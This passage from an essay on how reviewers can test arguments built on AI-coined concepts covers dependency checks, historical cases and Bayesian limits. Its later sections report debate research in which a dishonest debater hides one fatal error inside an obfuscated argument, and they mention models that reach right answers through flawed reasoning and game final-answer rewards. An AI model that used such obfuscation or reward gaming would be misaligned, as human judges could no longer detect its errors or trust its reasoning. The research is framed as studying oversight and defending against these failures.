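
Most coined concepts have no such structure, so the reviewer can only estimate how often they fail. If a claim fails in a fraction r of cases, the chance of n independent passes in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when r is about 3/n. After n passes with no failures, the reviewer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 passes.

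The estimate applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the tests. If the reviewer tests 300 typical firms but the argument concerns firms with one dominant supplier, the 1% bound may be far too low. Even where the estimate applies, the statement can still have rare exceptions. A thousand passes rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%, and Pólya's statement about prime factors fails for less than 0.04% of the numbers below a billion.

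An argument that picks the best of many options is especially risky. Suppose a program calculates the spread number correctly for 99% of 10,000 possible supply plans and doubles it for the other 1%. If the true values are evenly distributed between 1 and 10, the program will give about 55 plans a number above 10, and all of those numbers will be wrong. Anyone who recommends the plan with the highest spread number will therefore choose one of these.

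A low failure rate may also be too high for a long argument. If an argument uses a claim in 200 independent cases and the claim fails in 1% of them, the chance that all 200 are right is 13%. To raise that chance to 95%, the failure rate would have to be about 0.026%, and the reviewer would need almost 12,000 passes to show a rate that low.

The table gives examples of what a reviewer can write after each kind of pass.

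| Evidence | What the reviewer can write | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of every property in a uniqueness theorem | "This concept is the exponential of entropy." | Cases outside the theorem's conditions |
| Three random tests of a degree-20 identity over 1,000 values | "A false identity would pass with probability at most 0.000008." | Cases where the polynomial doesn't describe the concept |
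| 3,000 passed linearity tests | "With 95% confidence, a linear function matches at least 99.8% of the values." | Any particular value, unless self-corrected |
| 300 passes on random cases | "With 95% confidence, the claim fails in fewer than about 1% of such cases." | Chosen, rare or extreme cases |
| Passes on cases picked by hand | "The concept gives the right answer in these cases." | All other cases |

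If the argument uses the concept in only a few cases, the reviewer should test exactly those. The supply-risk report bases its advice on the spread numbers of six firms. Recalculating all six is quicker than testing 300 others, and the reviewer then doesn't have to estimate a failure rate.

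## Finding out whether the argument needs the concept

Recalculating six spread numbers is worthwhile only if the supply-risk report's advice depends on them. The advice may depend on only one property of the concept. A concept or property is load-bearing if the argument fails without it. The reviewer can find out what is load-bearing by removing the concept from the argument in four ways.

### Four ways to take the concept out

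The reviewer can start by replacing the term with its written definition and rereading each step. For example, "the firm's spread number is 4, so losing one supplier would do little harm" becomes "the squared shares add up to 1/4, so losing one supplier would do little harm". The everyday meaning of "spread" made the step look obvious. Without the word, the step plainly needs an argument, and no argument will work, because the largest share can be almost 1/√S. A firm with a spread number of 4 may place nearly half its orders with one supplier.

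Replacing the coined term with its definition does not change what the sentence means, because a proper definition is eliminable. It is best to replace only the coined term, not familiar ones, since definitions usually rest on other definitions. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026) reports that the chain of definitions beneath an ordinary definition in Mathlib has a median length of 7 and a maximum of 60.

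Deleting the concept is a harsher test. The reviewer strikes out the definition and every sentence that uses the term, then checks whether the conclusion still follows from what remains. If it doesn't, the reviewer restores the sentences one at a time until it does. For example, the search for counterexamples used a firm with four orders. Supplier A ships half the orders through a single port, and supplier B ships a quarter through each of two ports. If the supply-risk report recommends that A start using a second port, that advice still follows without the spread number, because closing A's port would stop half the orders. If the report also recommends spending two-thirds of the budget on finding suppliers and one-third on ports, nothing that remains supports that split.

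The reviewer can also keep the concept but hide its definition:

1. List every property of the concept that the argument cites.
2. Replace the name with a meaningless word, such as "blick", and assume only that blicks have the listed properties.
3. Go through the argument again and mark any step that no longer follows.

A marked step relies on something the argument never stated. The supply-risk report has no marked steps, because the division of the budget follows from three properties: k equal shares have a blick of k, blicks of independent distributions multiply, and blicks obey the chain rule. The argument never uses the squaring of the shares, so the reviewer only has to check whether 1/Σp² has these properties, and it doesn't obey the chain rule.

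Commelin and Topaz worked similarly when they listed the properties of Ext before anyone had defined it. Software can enforce the restriction too. Dafny is a language for writing programs and proving them correct. Its guide *What is brittleness?* (2023) recommends hiding definitions from the automatic prover where possible and revealing them only when necessary.

Finally, the reviewer can swap in a rival concept, recalculate every claim in order and see which step breaks.

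### Swapping in the exponential of entropy

For the four-order firm, the two concepts give these values, in natural logarithms:

| Step | Spread number | Exponential of entropy |
|---|---|---|
| log S for suppliers | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Average log S for ports, given the supplier | 0.347 | 0.347 |
| Total that the chain rule requires | 1.040 | 1.040 |
| log S for combinations, calculated directly | 0.981 | 1.040 |

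The average in the second row is ½ · 0 + ½ · log 2, because A uses one port and B uses two equally. The rival meets the requirement and the spread number doesn't.

The system's claims about equal shares and independent distributions hold for both concepts. The argument therefore depends on the chain rule, and it fails at that step when the spread number is swapped in. The suppliers' part of the total would then be 71% and the ports' part 35%, which add up to 106%.

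With the exponential of entropy, the parts are exactly two-thirds and one-third, and the division works. But changing the concept can change other advice. Suppose the firm is choosing between two plans. One divides its orders equally among five suppliers, and the other places half with one supplier and 1/18 with each of nine others. The first plan scores higher on the spread number, by 5 to 3.6, but the second scores higher on the exponential of entropy, by 6 to 5. So the reviewer can't just accept the rest of the report after making the swap.

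Which parts of the concept are essential also depends on the argument. The earlier prediction about fluctuating deliveries used the variance q(1 − q) · Σp², so it needs the squares. Using the exponential of entropy instead repairs the chain rule but breaks that prediction.

### When an idle claim shares the credit

The chain rule played no part in the prediction of 3.6 from the spread number. If the firm's delivery records match that prediction, the system therefore shouldn't claim that its theory of spread numbers, including the chain rule, has passed a hard test.

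Philosophers call this the tacking problem. *Hypothetico-Deductive Confirmation* (Sprenger 2011) reviews an account on which evidence confirms a hypothesis H if it is a successful prediction that follows from H. Anything that follows from H also follows from H combined with any other claim X. *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence* (Hawthorne and Fitelson 2004) points out that the evidence therefore also confirms "H and X", however irrelevant X may be. If confirming a theory also confirmed each of its parts, the delivery records would confirm every claim.

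Fitelson and Hawthorne reply with probabilities. Let H be the claim that the spread number describes the firm's fluctuations, and let X be an unrelated claim, such as that its insurance premiums will rise. Suppose the reviewer gives each a probability of 50%, independently, and the records had a 90% chance of matching if H is true and a 9% chance if it is false. A match then has these effects:

| | H | H and X |
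|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 50% | 25% |
| Probability after | 91% | 45% |
| Increase | 41 points | 20 points |
| After divided by before | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Likelihood ratio | 10 | 2.5 |

The probability of X alone stays at 50%, so on this view the records confirm the combination without confirming X. The combination gains less than H if we measure the gain by the increase in probability or by the likelihood ratio, but exactly as much if we divide the new probability by the old one.

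*Bayesianism and Irrelevant Conjunction* objects that such replies depend on the measure and only soften the conflict with intuition. It argues that the intuition is mistaken. *Irrelevant Conjunction* extends the problem to evidence that counts against H. If the records had not matched, H would have fallen by 40 points and "H and X" by only 20, so adding an irrelevant claim would have made the failure look smaller. In Error Statistics' *Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox* (2013), Mayo agrees with the philosopher Clark Glymour that a smaller boost hardly solves the real problem.

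For a reviewer that seems right, because the size of the boost doesn't show which claims the evidence bears on. A more useful reply gives credit only to those parts of a theory that someone needs in order to derive the prediction, which the reviewer can find by deletion. Its weakness is that the parts depend on how the author writes the theory down. Suppose the system writes:

- The firm is a networked buyer.
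- If the firm is a networked buyer, its deliveries fluctuate as they would with 3.6 equal suppliers.

The two sentences together are logically equivalent to the prediction plus the claim that the firm is a networked buyer. The argument may therefore not need the concept, even though the prediction doesn't follow from either sentence alone. To find out, the reviewer checks whether the proof of the second sentence uses its condition. If it doesn't, the reviewer can drop both the condition and the concept of a networked buyer.

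### Caloric and the speed of sound

Philosophers of science have debated the same question about whole theories. Many past theories made successful predictions but turned out to be false, and Larry Laudan took this as a reason to doubt that success is a sign of truth. Philip Kitcher answered that success supports only the "working" parts of a theory, meaning those that scientists needed to derive the prediction. Stathis Psillos defended a similar view with historical cases, including that of caloric, a fluid that many scientists around 1800 thought heat was made of.

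Pierre-Simon Laplace used the caloric theory to correct Newton's speed of sound. The square of the speed is the change in pressure divided by the change in density as the wave compresses the air. If the temperature stays constant, pressure P is proportional to density ρ, and the speed is √(P/ρ), or about 280 metres per second at 0 °C. The measured speed is about 331 metres per second. According to an LSE course page, Laplace reasoned that a sound wave heats the air by compressing it. In the caloric theory, compression turns latent caloric, which we can't feel, into caloric that we can feel. If the heat has no time to escape, pressure is proportional to ρ^γ, where γ is about 1.4 for air, and the speed is √(γP/ρ), or about 331 metres per second.

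Here we can replace "caloric" with a placeholder such as "whatever warms air when it is compressed quickly". The derivation stays the same, because it uses only the warming and the lack of time for heat to escape. Psillos therefore held that the success did not depend on heat being a fluid. Critics such as Hasok Chang reply that scientists of the time reasoned from the fluid's properties, so the fluid was central to their success. Others object that Psillos's defenders use hindsight to identify the parts of a theory responsible for its success, by looking for what later science kept.

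Cañas treats the dispute as a conflict between historical reconstructions, and would settle it by how well each accounts for what Joseph Black and Antoine Lavoisier wrote about whether heat is material. Myrvold (2019), in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, adds that names can mislead here, because scientists may keep a term while their theory changes radically, or drop one while much of the theory stays the same.

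The disagreement is partly about which part of the reasoning to examine. The formula for the speed of sound does not need caloric, but caloric gave Laplace a reason to expect that compression would heat the air. That premise also has direct support, since anyone who uses a bicycle pump can feel the heat. If an AI system justifies a premise with a coined concept, the reviewer should look for similar independent support. Without it, the argument depends on the concept even if the concept does not appear in the later equations.

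### What software can check

Proof assistants can show which results a proof uses. In the Lean discussion *Something like `#print dependencies my_theorem`?*, Colboubrani (2025) compared direct and indirect dependencies. The proof that (ab)c = a(bc) for whole numbers uses six named theorems directly and 19 in all, while the proof of another theorem uses four directly and 431 in all. A proof may therefore depend on a coined concept through a lemma without mentioning the concept, so the reviewer needs the full list of dependencies.

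Mathlib also has a command that lists results a chosen theorem does not use. Inoue (2025) asked for such a tool in *how to get unused declarations?*, and another user in the thread described analysing a dependency graph to find unused results in the company Math Inc's proof of the prime number theorem. Other Lean checks look for inputs or hypotheses that a proof or definition never uses. Their warnings do not always indicate a mistake. Pechersky (2022), in *unusedArguments linter not referencing nolints*, reported a warning for a function meant to return its first input and ignore its second.

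Program verifiers can find assumptions that a proof didn't use. Binary search, an example in Dafny (2023), looks up a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range to search. A programmer might assume that the list is sorted and prove that the search never reads outside it. This proof doesn't need the assumption, because the midpoint of the range always lies inside the list, whatever the order of the values. But the assumption is needed to prove that the search finds any value the list contains.

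Tomb and Joshi (2025), in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, ran such checks on four collections of Dafny code and got 707 warnings. About three-quarters concerned assumptions or intermediate claims that no proof needed. Another 69 came from a contradiction in Dafny's background axioms, which can make a proof of any goal succeed. The method can miss unnecessary assumptions because the solver reports a set of facts sufficient for the proof, but not always the smallest one. It can also flag a claim that is logically unnecessary but that the solver needs as a hint, so removing it makes verification fail.

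Vacuity detection changes the specification instead. If engineers can replace part of a specification with any other statement and the system still passes, that part has no effect on the result. Hardware engineers reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design, and that these passes always indicated a real problem.

In *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties*, Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen (2016) look for a small set of parts of a system that is enough to prove a property. Their example is a filter that combines each input with the previous output, takes the absolute value of the result and adds it to a running total. The total never becomes negative, however the filter combines the two numbers. The proof can therefore leave out the combining step, even though the total's value depends on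 it.

The simplest way to find such a set is to delete one claim at a time and check whether the argument still works. If it does, the claim stays out, and otherwise it goes back in. Suppose the conclusion needs either claim A or claim B, and the argument contains both. If the reviewer restores A before deleting B, each will seem unnecessary, but the argument fails if both are removed. The reviewer should therefore leave a claim out once the argument has worked without it, and remember that another order might have kept a different claim.

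### Removing steps from a model's reasoning

Researchers use similar deletions to find out which parts of a language model's written reasoning affect its answer. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, the model had probably not relied on the part they removed or altered.

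Forcing a model to answer early can hide a step's influence. If the model always writes a crucial sentence near the end, every answer forced before that point may be wrong, whatever the earlier sentences contributed. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) instead let the model continue 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it, and compared the final answers. From the first group, they used only continuations in which the model wrote something with a different meaning in place of the original sentence.

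They applied this to 20 solutions that a 14-billion-parameter model wrote for ten mathematics problems. Sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt had more influence than calculations, although calculations had ranked highest when influence was measured by forced answers. This is probably because choosing a method largely determines which calculations follow.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how much a reasoning step influenced a model's answer by slightly changing the numbers in the step. They did this once with the earlier steps intact, to see whether the answer depended on the step, and once with the earlier steps altered too, to see whether the step could lead to the answer without them. A step's score is the average size of the two effects on the model's confidence in its original answer. On a set of competition mathematics problems, nearly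 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B had almost no effect. Even sentences in which a model appeared to check its own work could have little effect. Another model kept most of its accuracy when the researchers removed the lower-scoring half of its reasoning steps.

A step can look less important than it is when it is the only one removed. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that models could often recover the right answer from other steps after an important one was removed.

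These experiments show what influenced the model, which may differ from what the conclusion logically requires. A model that has already learned an answer can give it without using a step that the proof needs. Resampling is the most useful idea for a reviewer to borrow. The reviewer can ask the system for several new arguments for the same conclusion and forbid the coined concept. If one of them works with familiar terms, the reviewer can check that argument instead, after confirming that it doesn't use the same formula under another name.

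### Concepts that shorten a proof

A conclusion may follow without a concept even though nobody could write out a proof that avoids the concept. George Boolos gave an example using a function f that grows extremely fast. Its first values are f(1, n) = 2n and f(2, n) = 2ⁿ, and f(3, n) is a tower of n twos, so f(3, 5) already has 19,729 digits. Suppose that 1 has some property, and that whenever a number has it, the next number has it too. Then f(5, 5) has the property.

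A proof without lemmas has to proceed from each number to the next. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) puts its length at around f(5, 5) steps, too many to write down in this universe. Boolos also gave a short proof in a logic that allows statements about properties. The useful concept there is an "inductive" property, one that holds for 1 and, whenever it holds for a number, also holds for the next.

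Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) found in *Who Finds the Short Proof?* that people had to give automatic provers only suitable shorthand definitions, and the provers found the lemmas themselves. Given the definition of an inductive property, the provers finished the proof in milliseconds.

Replacing the word "inductive" with its definition would make the short proof only a little longer. Without the concept and the lemmas about it, a proof still exists, but nobody can write it out. So a reviewer who deletes a concept and then can't reach the conclusion hasn't shown that the conclusion logically depends on the concept. The reviewer still has to check the concept carefully, because the only available proof uses it.

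Replacing a concept with its definition can also become impractical when concepts build on one another. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) expanded entries in Mathlib down to basic symbols and found that each layer of definitions roughly doubled the length. At that rate, expanding an argument with twenty layers of coined concepts would make it about a million times longer. The longest Mathlib entry came to about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols. Barkeshli and colleagues compare nested definitions to place notation, which lets us write a million with seven digits instead of a million strokes.

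Savings this large are rare in the AI-written proofs measured so far. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compared Lean proofs with versions that wrote out every intermediate claim wherever it was used. In a sample of 96 projects from OpenAI's library, 40% of proofs were longer than their written-out versions, compared with 13% in Mathlib and 26% in two human research efforts.

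A claim used only once cannot shorten a proof in this sense. Such claims made up 82% of the intermediate claims in OpenAI's proofs and 74% of those in Mathlib, where they may still help readers follow the proof. OpenAI's proofs also achieved only 31% of the shortening available from reusing repeated pieces, compared with 73% in Mathlib. Automated tactics account for part of the gap, and among proofs that don't use them the figures are 55% and 86%.

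Unused hypotheses are a weaker sign of AI writing. They made up 12% of hypotheses in OpenAI's projects, 8% in Mathlib and 14% in the human research projects.

Aryal's measure counts only exact repetitions, so it misses what mathematicians often save by stating a lemma in general form and applying it to several different cases. A coined concept that covers several similar cases could therefore shorten an argument a great deal and still appear to save nothing.

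## Why a tested concept does not make the reasoning sound

Replacing the spread number with the exponential of entropy fixes the failed chain rule in the supply-risk report, and the new concept passes the tests. A short calculation shows that this should make the reviewer only slightly more confident in the whole report, though the reviewer may feel much more confident.

Suppose the reviewer starts with a credence of 0.30 that the argument is sound. If it is sound, its concept passes the tests with probability 0.95. If it is flawed, the concept still passes with probability 0.90, because most flawed arguments go wrong somewhere else. By Bayes' rule, the credence after a pass is

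0.30 × 0.95 / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.285/0.915 ≈ 0.31.

Now suppose the reviewer runs a test aimed at the argument itself. A sound argument still passes with probability 0.95, but a flawed one passes with probability only 0.20. A pass then gives

0.285/(0.285 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.285/0.425 ≈ 0.67.

Twenty-nine independent tests of the first kind would have the same effect as one of the second. Testing the concept is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and a failure is more informative than a pass. With these invented figures, a failure lowers the credence to 0.18, and it should fall much further if the argument needs the property that failed.

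### Using the concept where nobody tested it

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the best-known example of a concept that passes every available test and still misleads. In one version, an object is "grue" if someone observes it before 1 January 2030 and it is green, or if nobody observes it before then and it is blue. Every emerald that people have examined is green, and so is grue. The definition is exact, some things satisfy it and others don't, and predictions based on it have been correct about the colour of each newly found emerald. But "all emeralds are grue" implies that emeralds first observed from 2030 onwards will be blue.

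Goodman argued that whether a concept's definition mentions a date depends on the language one starts with. This was his reply to the objection that a respectable concept shouldn't mention one. Let "bleen" mean blue if observed before 2030 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need the date to define "green", as grue before 2030 and bleen afterwards.

Goodman's own solution was that we should rely on "green" because it is entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many successful predictions and have never used "grue" in any. Others answer that green is a natural property and grue is not. Emeralds are green because traces of chromium or vanadium absorb certain wavelengths of light, whether or not anyone has looked at the stone.

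Entrenchment helps little with a coined concept. Every coined concept is new, so the rule would count against a good one as much as against grue. Appealing to natural properties is more useful because it leads the reviewer to ask why the untested cases should behave like the tested ones.

Suppose the firm's delivery records match the spread number's prediction of 3.6 equal suppliers, and the report then uses this figure to argue that the firm could ride out a dock strike. The records come from ordinary weeks, in which suppliers fail independently. In a strike they fail together. If the failures of any two suppliers have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the deliveries is

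q(1 − q) · [Σp² + ρ(1 − Σp²)],

where q is again the chance that a supplier fails. For this firm Σp² is 0.278. With a correlation of 0.3, deliveries fluctuate as they would with 2.0 independent equal suppliers, and with a correlation of 1, as they would with a single supplier. More records from ordinary weeks would not reveal this, however many the reviewer checked.

### Kempe's chains

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map on a plane or sphere so that neighbouring countries have different colours. His central concept was sound and mathematicians still use it, but the proof was wrong.

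Sipka, in *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem*, retells the argument in modern terms. Every map has a country X with at most five neighbours. If X is removed, the rest of the map can be coloured with four colours, by induction. If the neighbours of X use only three colours, X can have the fourth. Otherwise, part of the map must be recoloured to free a colour for X.

For this Kempe used what we now call a Kempe chain. It consists of all the countries one can reach from a given country by passing only through countries of two chosen colours. Swapping the two colours throughout a chain never gives two neighbours the same colour.

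The proof is correct when X has four neighbours, in order A (red), B (blue), C (green) and D (yellow). If the red-green chain from A doesn't reach C, swapping its colours turns A green and frees red for X. If the chain does reach C, it forms a ring with X that separates B from D. The blue-yellow chain from B then can't reach D, so swapping its colours turns B yellow and frees blue for X.

With five neighbours, one colour appears twice. The difficult case has A red, B blue, C yellow, D green and E blue, where A's red-yellow chain reaches C and its red-green chain reaches D. These chains form rings that enclose B and E respectively. Kempe therefore swapped blue with green in the chain from B, and blue with yellow in the chain from E. This should make B green and E yellow, leaving blue for X.

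Each swap is harmless alone, but the two can interfere if the rings cross at a red country. The first swap may change a green country in the red-green ring to blue, which breaks the ring that enclosed E's chain. That chain may then reach C, and then the second swap turns C blue and X still has no colour. Making both swaps at once doesn't help, because two neighbouring countries may then both turn blue. Percy Heawood published a map in 1890 on which this happens, and wrote that "either transposition prevents the other from being of any avail".

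Tests of the chains would not have revealed the mistake, because everything Kempe assumed about a single chain is true. *The Five-Colour Theorem* recounts how Heawood used the same chains to prove that five colours are always enough. With five colours, the only difficult case is an X with five neighbours of five different colours. The reasoning used for four neighbours shows that one swap frees a colour, so the proof never needs a second swap. According to *Brooks' Theorem and Beyond* (2014), Mel'nikov and Vizing used Kempe chains in 1969 to give an elegant proof of another colouring theorem.

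Testing the conclusion would not have exposed the error in Kempe's proof either, because the four-colour theorem is true. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in the 1970s with the help of a computer. Heawood's map also needs only four colours. It is a counterexample to a step in Kempe's proof, and one can find such a counterexample only by following the steps.

Even testing Kempe's method on a map exposes its flaw only if the map is one on which it can fail. Gethner, Kallichanda and colleagues (2009), in *How false is Kempe's proof of the Four Color Theorem?*, turned the method into a program. It always works for maps of up to eight countries, and they found no failures on the maps formed by the faces or corners of the cube, octahedron, dodecahedron and icosahedron. On one map of nine countries, four of their five groups found that it failed for about 14% of the orders in which it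 could process the countries, while the fifth group's version failed for 3.6%. On Heawood's map, the failure rates ranged from about 0.4% to 7%. According to Sipka, none of the sixteen diagrams in Kempe's paper showed the argument applied to a map of any complexity.

### A right formula from wrong orbits

Kempe's conclusion was true although the proof failed, and in physics a calculation can even give the right numbers from a wrong picture. Hydrogen emits light at particular wavelengths, and some of its spectral lines consist of several lines very close together. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld explained this fine structure by letting the electron move in ellipses as well as circles and by applying special relativity, which makes its mass depend on its speed. To a good approximation, the energy levels are

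E = −(13.6 eV/n²) · [1 + (α²/n²)(n/k − 3/4)],

where α is about 1/137, n is the number of the level and k describes the shape of the orbit. For n = 2, k can be 1 or 2, so n/k is 2 or 1. The two energies then differ by 13.6 eV × α²/16, or about 0.000045 eV, which agrees with experiment.

Paul Dirac's 1928 relativistic quantum theory gives exactly the same formula but has no elliptical orbits. In Dirac's theory, the fine structure depends on the electron's spin, which Sommerfeld's theory left out. Suslov (2024), in *The "Sommerfeld Puzzle" and Its Extensions*, recalls that Werner Heisenberg called the agreement a miracle and Erwin Schrödinger called it a computational accident.

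Schrödinger's relativistic equation corrected one of Sommerfeld's two mistakes but made the prediction worse. It replaced the orbits with waves while still leaving out spin, and according to *The Dirac equation* (2025) it gave k − 1/2 where Sommerfeld had k. For n = 2, the ratio n/k is then 4 or 4/3 instead of 2 or 1. The gap between the two values is therefore 8/3 times too large, and *Old Quantum Mechanics by Bohr and Sommerfeld from a Modern Perspective* (2025) gives the same figure.

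Physicists usually explain this by saying that the two mistakes cancel. *Two Wrongs Make One Right* (Pizzochero, 2025) also discusses a different explanation by the philosopher Peter Vickers, who argues that Sommerfeld's theory shared enough mathematical structure with Dirac's to give the right formula. On that view the success was less of an accident, but neither explanation attributes it to the elliptical orbits.

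Pizzochero's main example is a clearer case of cancellation. In 1900 Paul Drude treated the electrons in a metal as a gas and calculated how the metal's conduction of heat is related to its conduction of electricity. The result depends on the square of the electrons' speed multiplied by their heat capacity. At room temperature, Drude's theory makes the squared speed about 100 times too small and the heat capacity about 100 times too large, so the errors nearly cancel. The calculation gives 1.10 × 10⁻⁸ in the usual units, and measured values are around 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. Correcting only the speed would have made the result wrong by a factor of about 100. Drude also made a mistake that doubled the published result, which brought it even closer to the measurements.

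Language models get right answers from wrong reasoning too. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a solution in which the model derived x = −827 from a wrong equation, then gave the correct value, x = 73, on the next line. In another case, the required answer was only m + n, and a wrong pair of numbers had the same sum as the right pair. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that models often reached correct answers to olympiad problems through flawed reasoning. Training may not discourage this if it rewards only the final answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) acknowledges that its own measure of accuracy has this weakness.

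### A hundred steps at 99% each

An argument can also be doubtful even when each step looks sound. If a reviewer is 99% sure of each of 100 steps, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all the steps are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 36.6%. If the coined concept accounts for one step, removing all doubt about that step raises the chance only to 37.0%.

The 37% figure depends on the doubts being independent. If they all come from one possible misunderstanding, the whole argument may have a 99% chance of being right. If no two steps can be wrong together, the chance may be zero.

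Researchers met this problem when they tested debate, a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems defend opposite answers, and a person judges which is right. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described trials in which people played the debaters and argued about physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build what they called an obfuscated argument, which contained a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even for an opponent who knew that the conclusion was false.

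If a number with hundreds of digits is the product of two large primes, a quick calculation shows that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater can still claim that it has no prime factor below some value and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the opponent can't say which without making progress on factoring the number.

Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe for defending a false statement F. The debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. A similar trick splits each claim in two again, and exactly one of the resulting pieces is always false. After ten rounds, only one of the 1,024 claims is false. A judge who checks 100 at random has about a 10% chance of finding it.

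To favour the honest debater, the judge also often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim, a level of confidence that Barnes and Christiano consider probably unreasonable. They add that an expert's concepts can make an argument much shorter, but the expert may trust those concepts because of long experience that a layperson doesn't have. Someone reviewing a concept coined by an AI lacks that experience too.

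*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduced a later protocol that avoids the need to find the error. In prover-estimator debate, the prover divides a claim into subclaims and the estimator gives a probability for each. The prover then has to pick a subclaim and say whether its probability is too high or too low. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false, and the prover gains very little by attacking any of them.

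This also makes it possible to defeat a correct argument that depends on many delicate steps, so an honest prover is sure of winning only with a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was mistaken because that version defined stability with conditional probabilities. The corrected definition uses the probability of each subclaim by itself.

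*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the guarantee and shows why stability matters. Suppose a claim counts as true if most papers in a field support it, and a debater says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, the debater must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of the ones said to support it. Checking one of those at random therefore has at least a 1/4 chance of exposing the error, and eleven checks raise the chance to about 96%. If the debater says that only 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single error can overturn the majority, so the judge has to check all 50.

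The majority of two-thirds has ρ = 4, so 1% doubt about each paper leaves at most 4% doubt about the majority. A chain of 100 steps that must all hold has ρ = 100, so 1% doubt about each step can leave no confidence in the chain at all. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Mathematical proofs are usually chains, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest formal proof for them. For other arguments, the reviewer can ask the system for several separate reasons, so that the conclusion still stands if one of them fails.

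### When success would be a miracle

Many philosophers would object that this is too pessimistic, because an argument with bad reasoning would be very unlikely to keep producing surprising results that turn out to be true. J. J. C. Smart similarly argued that electrons must be real, since otherwise the success of theories about them would be a series of lucky accidents. Hilary Putnam said that such success would otherwise be a miracle, and philosophers now call this the no-miracles argument.

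Passing tests can support the conclusion that an argument is sound. Suppose an argument with a 0.30 probability of being sound passes three independent tests of the stronger kind, each of which a sound argument passes with probability 0.95 and a flawed one with probability 0.20. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is sound rises to 0.98. But if only one in a hundred such arguments is sound to begin with, the same three passes raise the probability only to 0.52. The reviewer therefore needs some idea of how often the system's arguments are sound.

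The successes also have to be independent. Sommerfeld got many spectral lines right, but he got them all from one formula. After the first few, further lines were good evidence for the formula but almost none for his elliptical orbits, since any other theory with the same formula would have predicted the same lines. Bohr's prediction for helium likewise supported the correction for the nucleus's motion, which physicists kept after they gave up his orbits.

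Selection can also make success less surprising. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen compared theories to species, arguing that we see only successful ones because the others have died out. Jarrett Leplin replied that this explains why we have successful theories but not why a particular theory succeeds. Van Fraassen's point gives a reviewer reason to ask how many arguments the system discarded before it presented this one.

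Defenders of the no-miracles argument can treat Drude's theory as an exception, just as high exam marks usually show that students understand the subject even if one student cheated. Pizzochero finds this reply weak because the debate is about why particular theories succeeded. Reviewers are also judging a particular argument, so a general link between success and truth can only set their initial confidence. The no-miracles argument is most convincing when successful predictions come from several different steps of the reasoning, because a lucky cancellation at one step would not explain them all.

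### Tests aimed at the reasoning

Checking intermediate conclusions is the most direct way to test an argument. Drude's final figure looked good, but the heat capacity he used to reach it was about 100 times too large, and measurements on metals showed that the electrons could not contribute that much. A reviewer of Kempe's proof would colour a map and check after the first swap whether the second ring was still intact.

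*Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking mathematical reasoning step by step, requires graders to mark a step wrong if it relies on an earlier mistake, even if the step's own calculation is right. If a proof covers a second case "by a similar argument", graders must confirm that the assumptions of the first case also hold in the second.

Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, measured what such checking can add. A language model had to write out every step in detail and record what it took from the proof, the literature and routine background knowledge. The test set had 21 research-level proofs that experts had judged, ten of them invalid. The step-by-step check rejected all ten, while a model that read each proof as a whole accepted two, which happens to match the pass rate of 0.20 used in the calculation with Bayes' rule. Both of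 those proofs made false mathematics that the model didn't know look rigorous.

It also failed to verify three of the eleven valid proofs, because the model lacked conventions that specialists leave unstated. It caught all ten invalid proofs, but with so small a sample, it could still miss up to about 26% of them in the long run. Even at that rate, a pass would raise a credence of 0.30 to about 0.55, far more than the pass for the concept did.

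The reviewer can also check the result by calculating expected losses. For the firm with four orders, which has two equal suppliers and three ports with shares of ½, ¼ and ¼, the repaired report still recommends spending two-thirds of the budget on suppliers and one-third on ports. Suppose every supplier and every port has a 2% chance of failing in a given week. The expected loss from supplier failures is 2% × (½ + ½), or 2% of the orders. The expected loss from port failures is 2% × (½ + ¼ + ¼), which is also 2%. This calculation gives no reason to spend twice as much on suppliers, so the report still needs to justify dividing the money in proportion to the spread.

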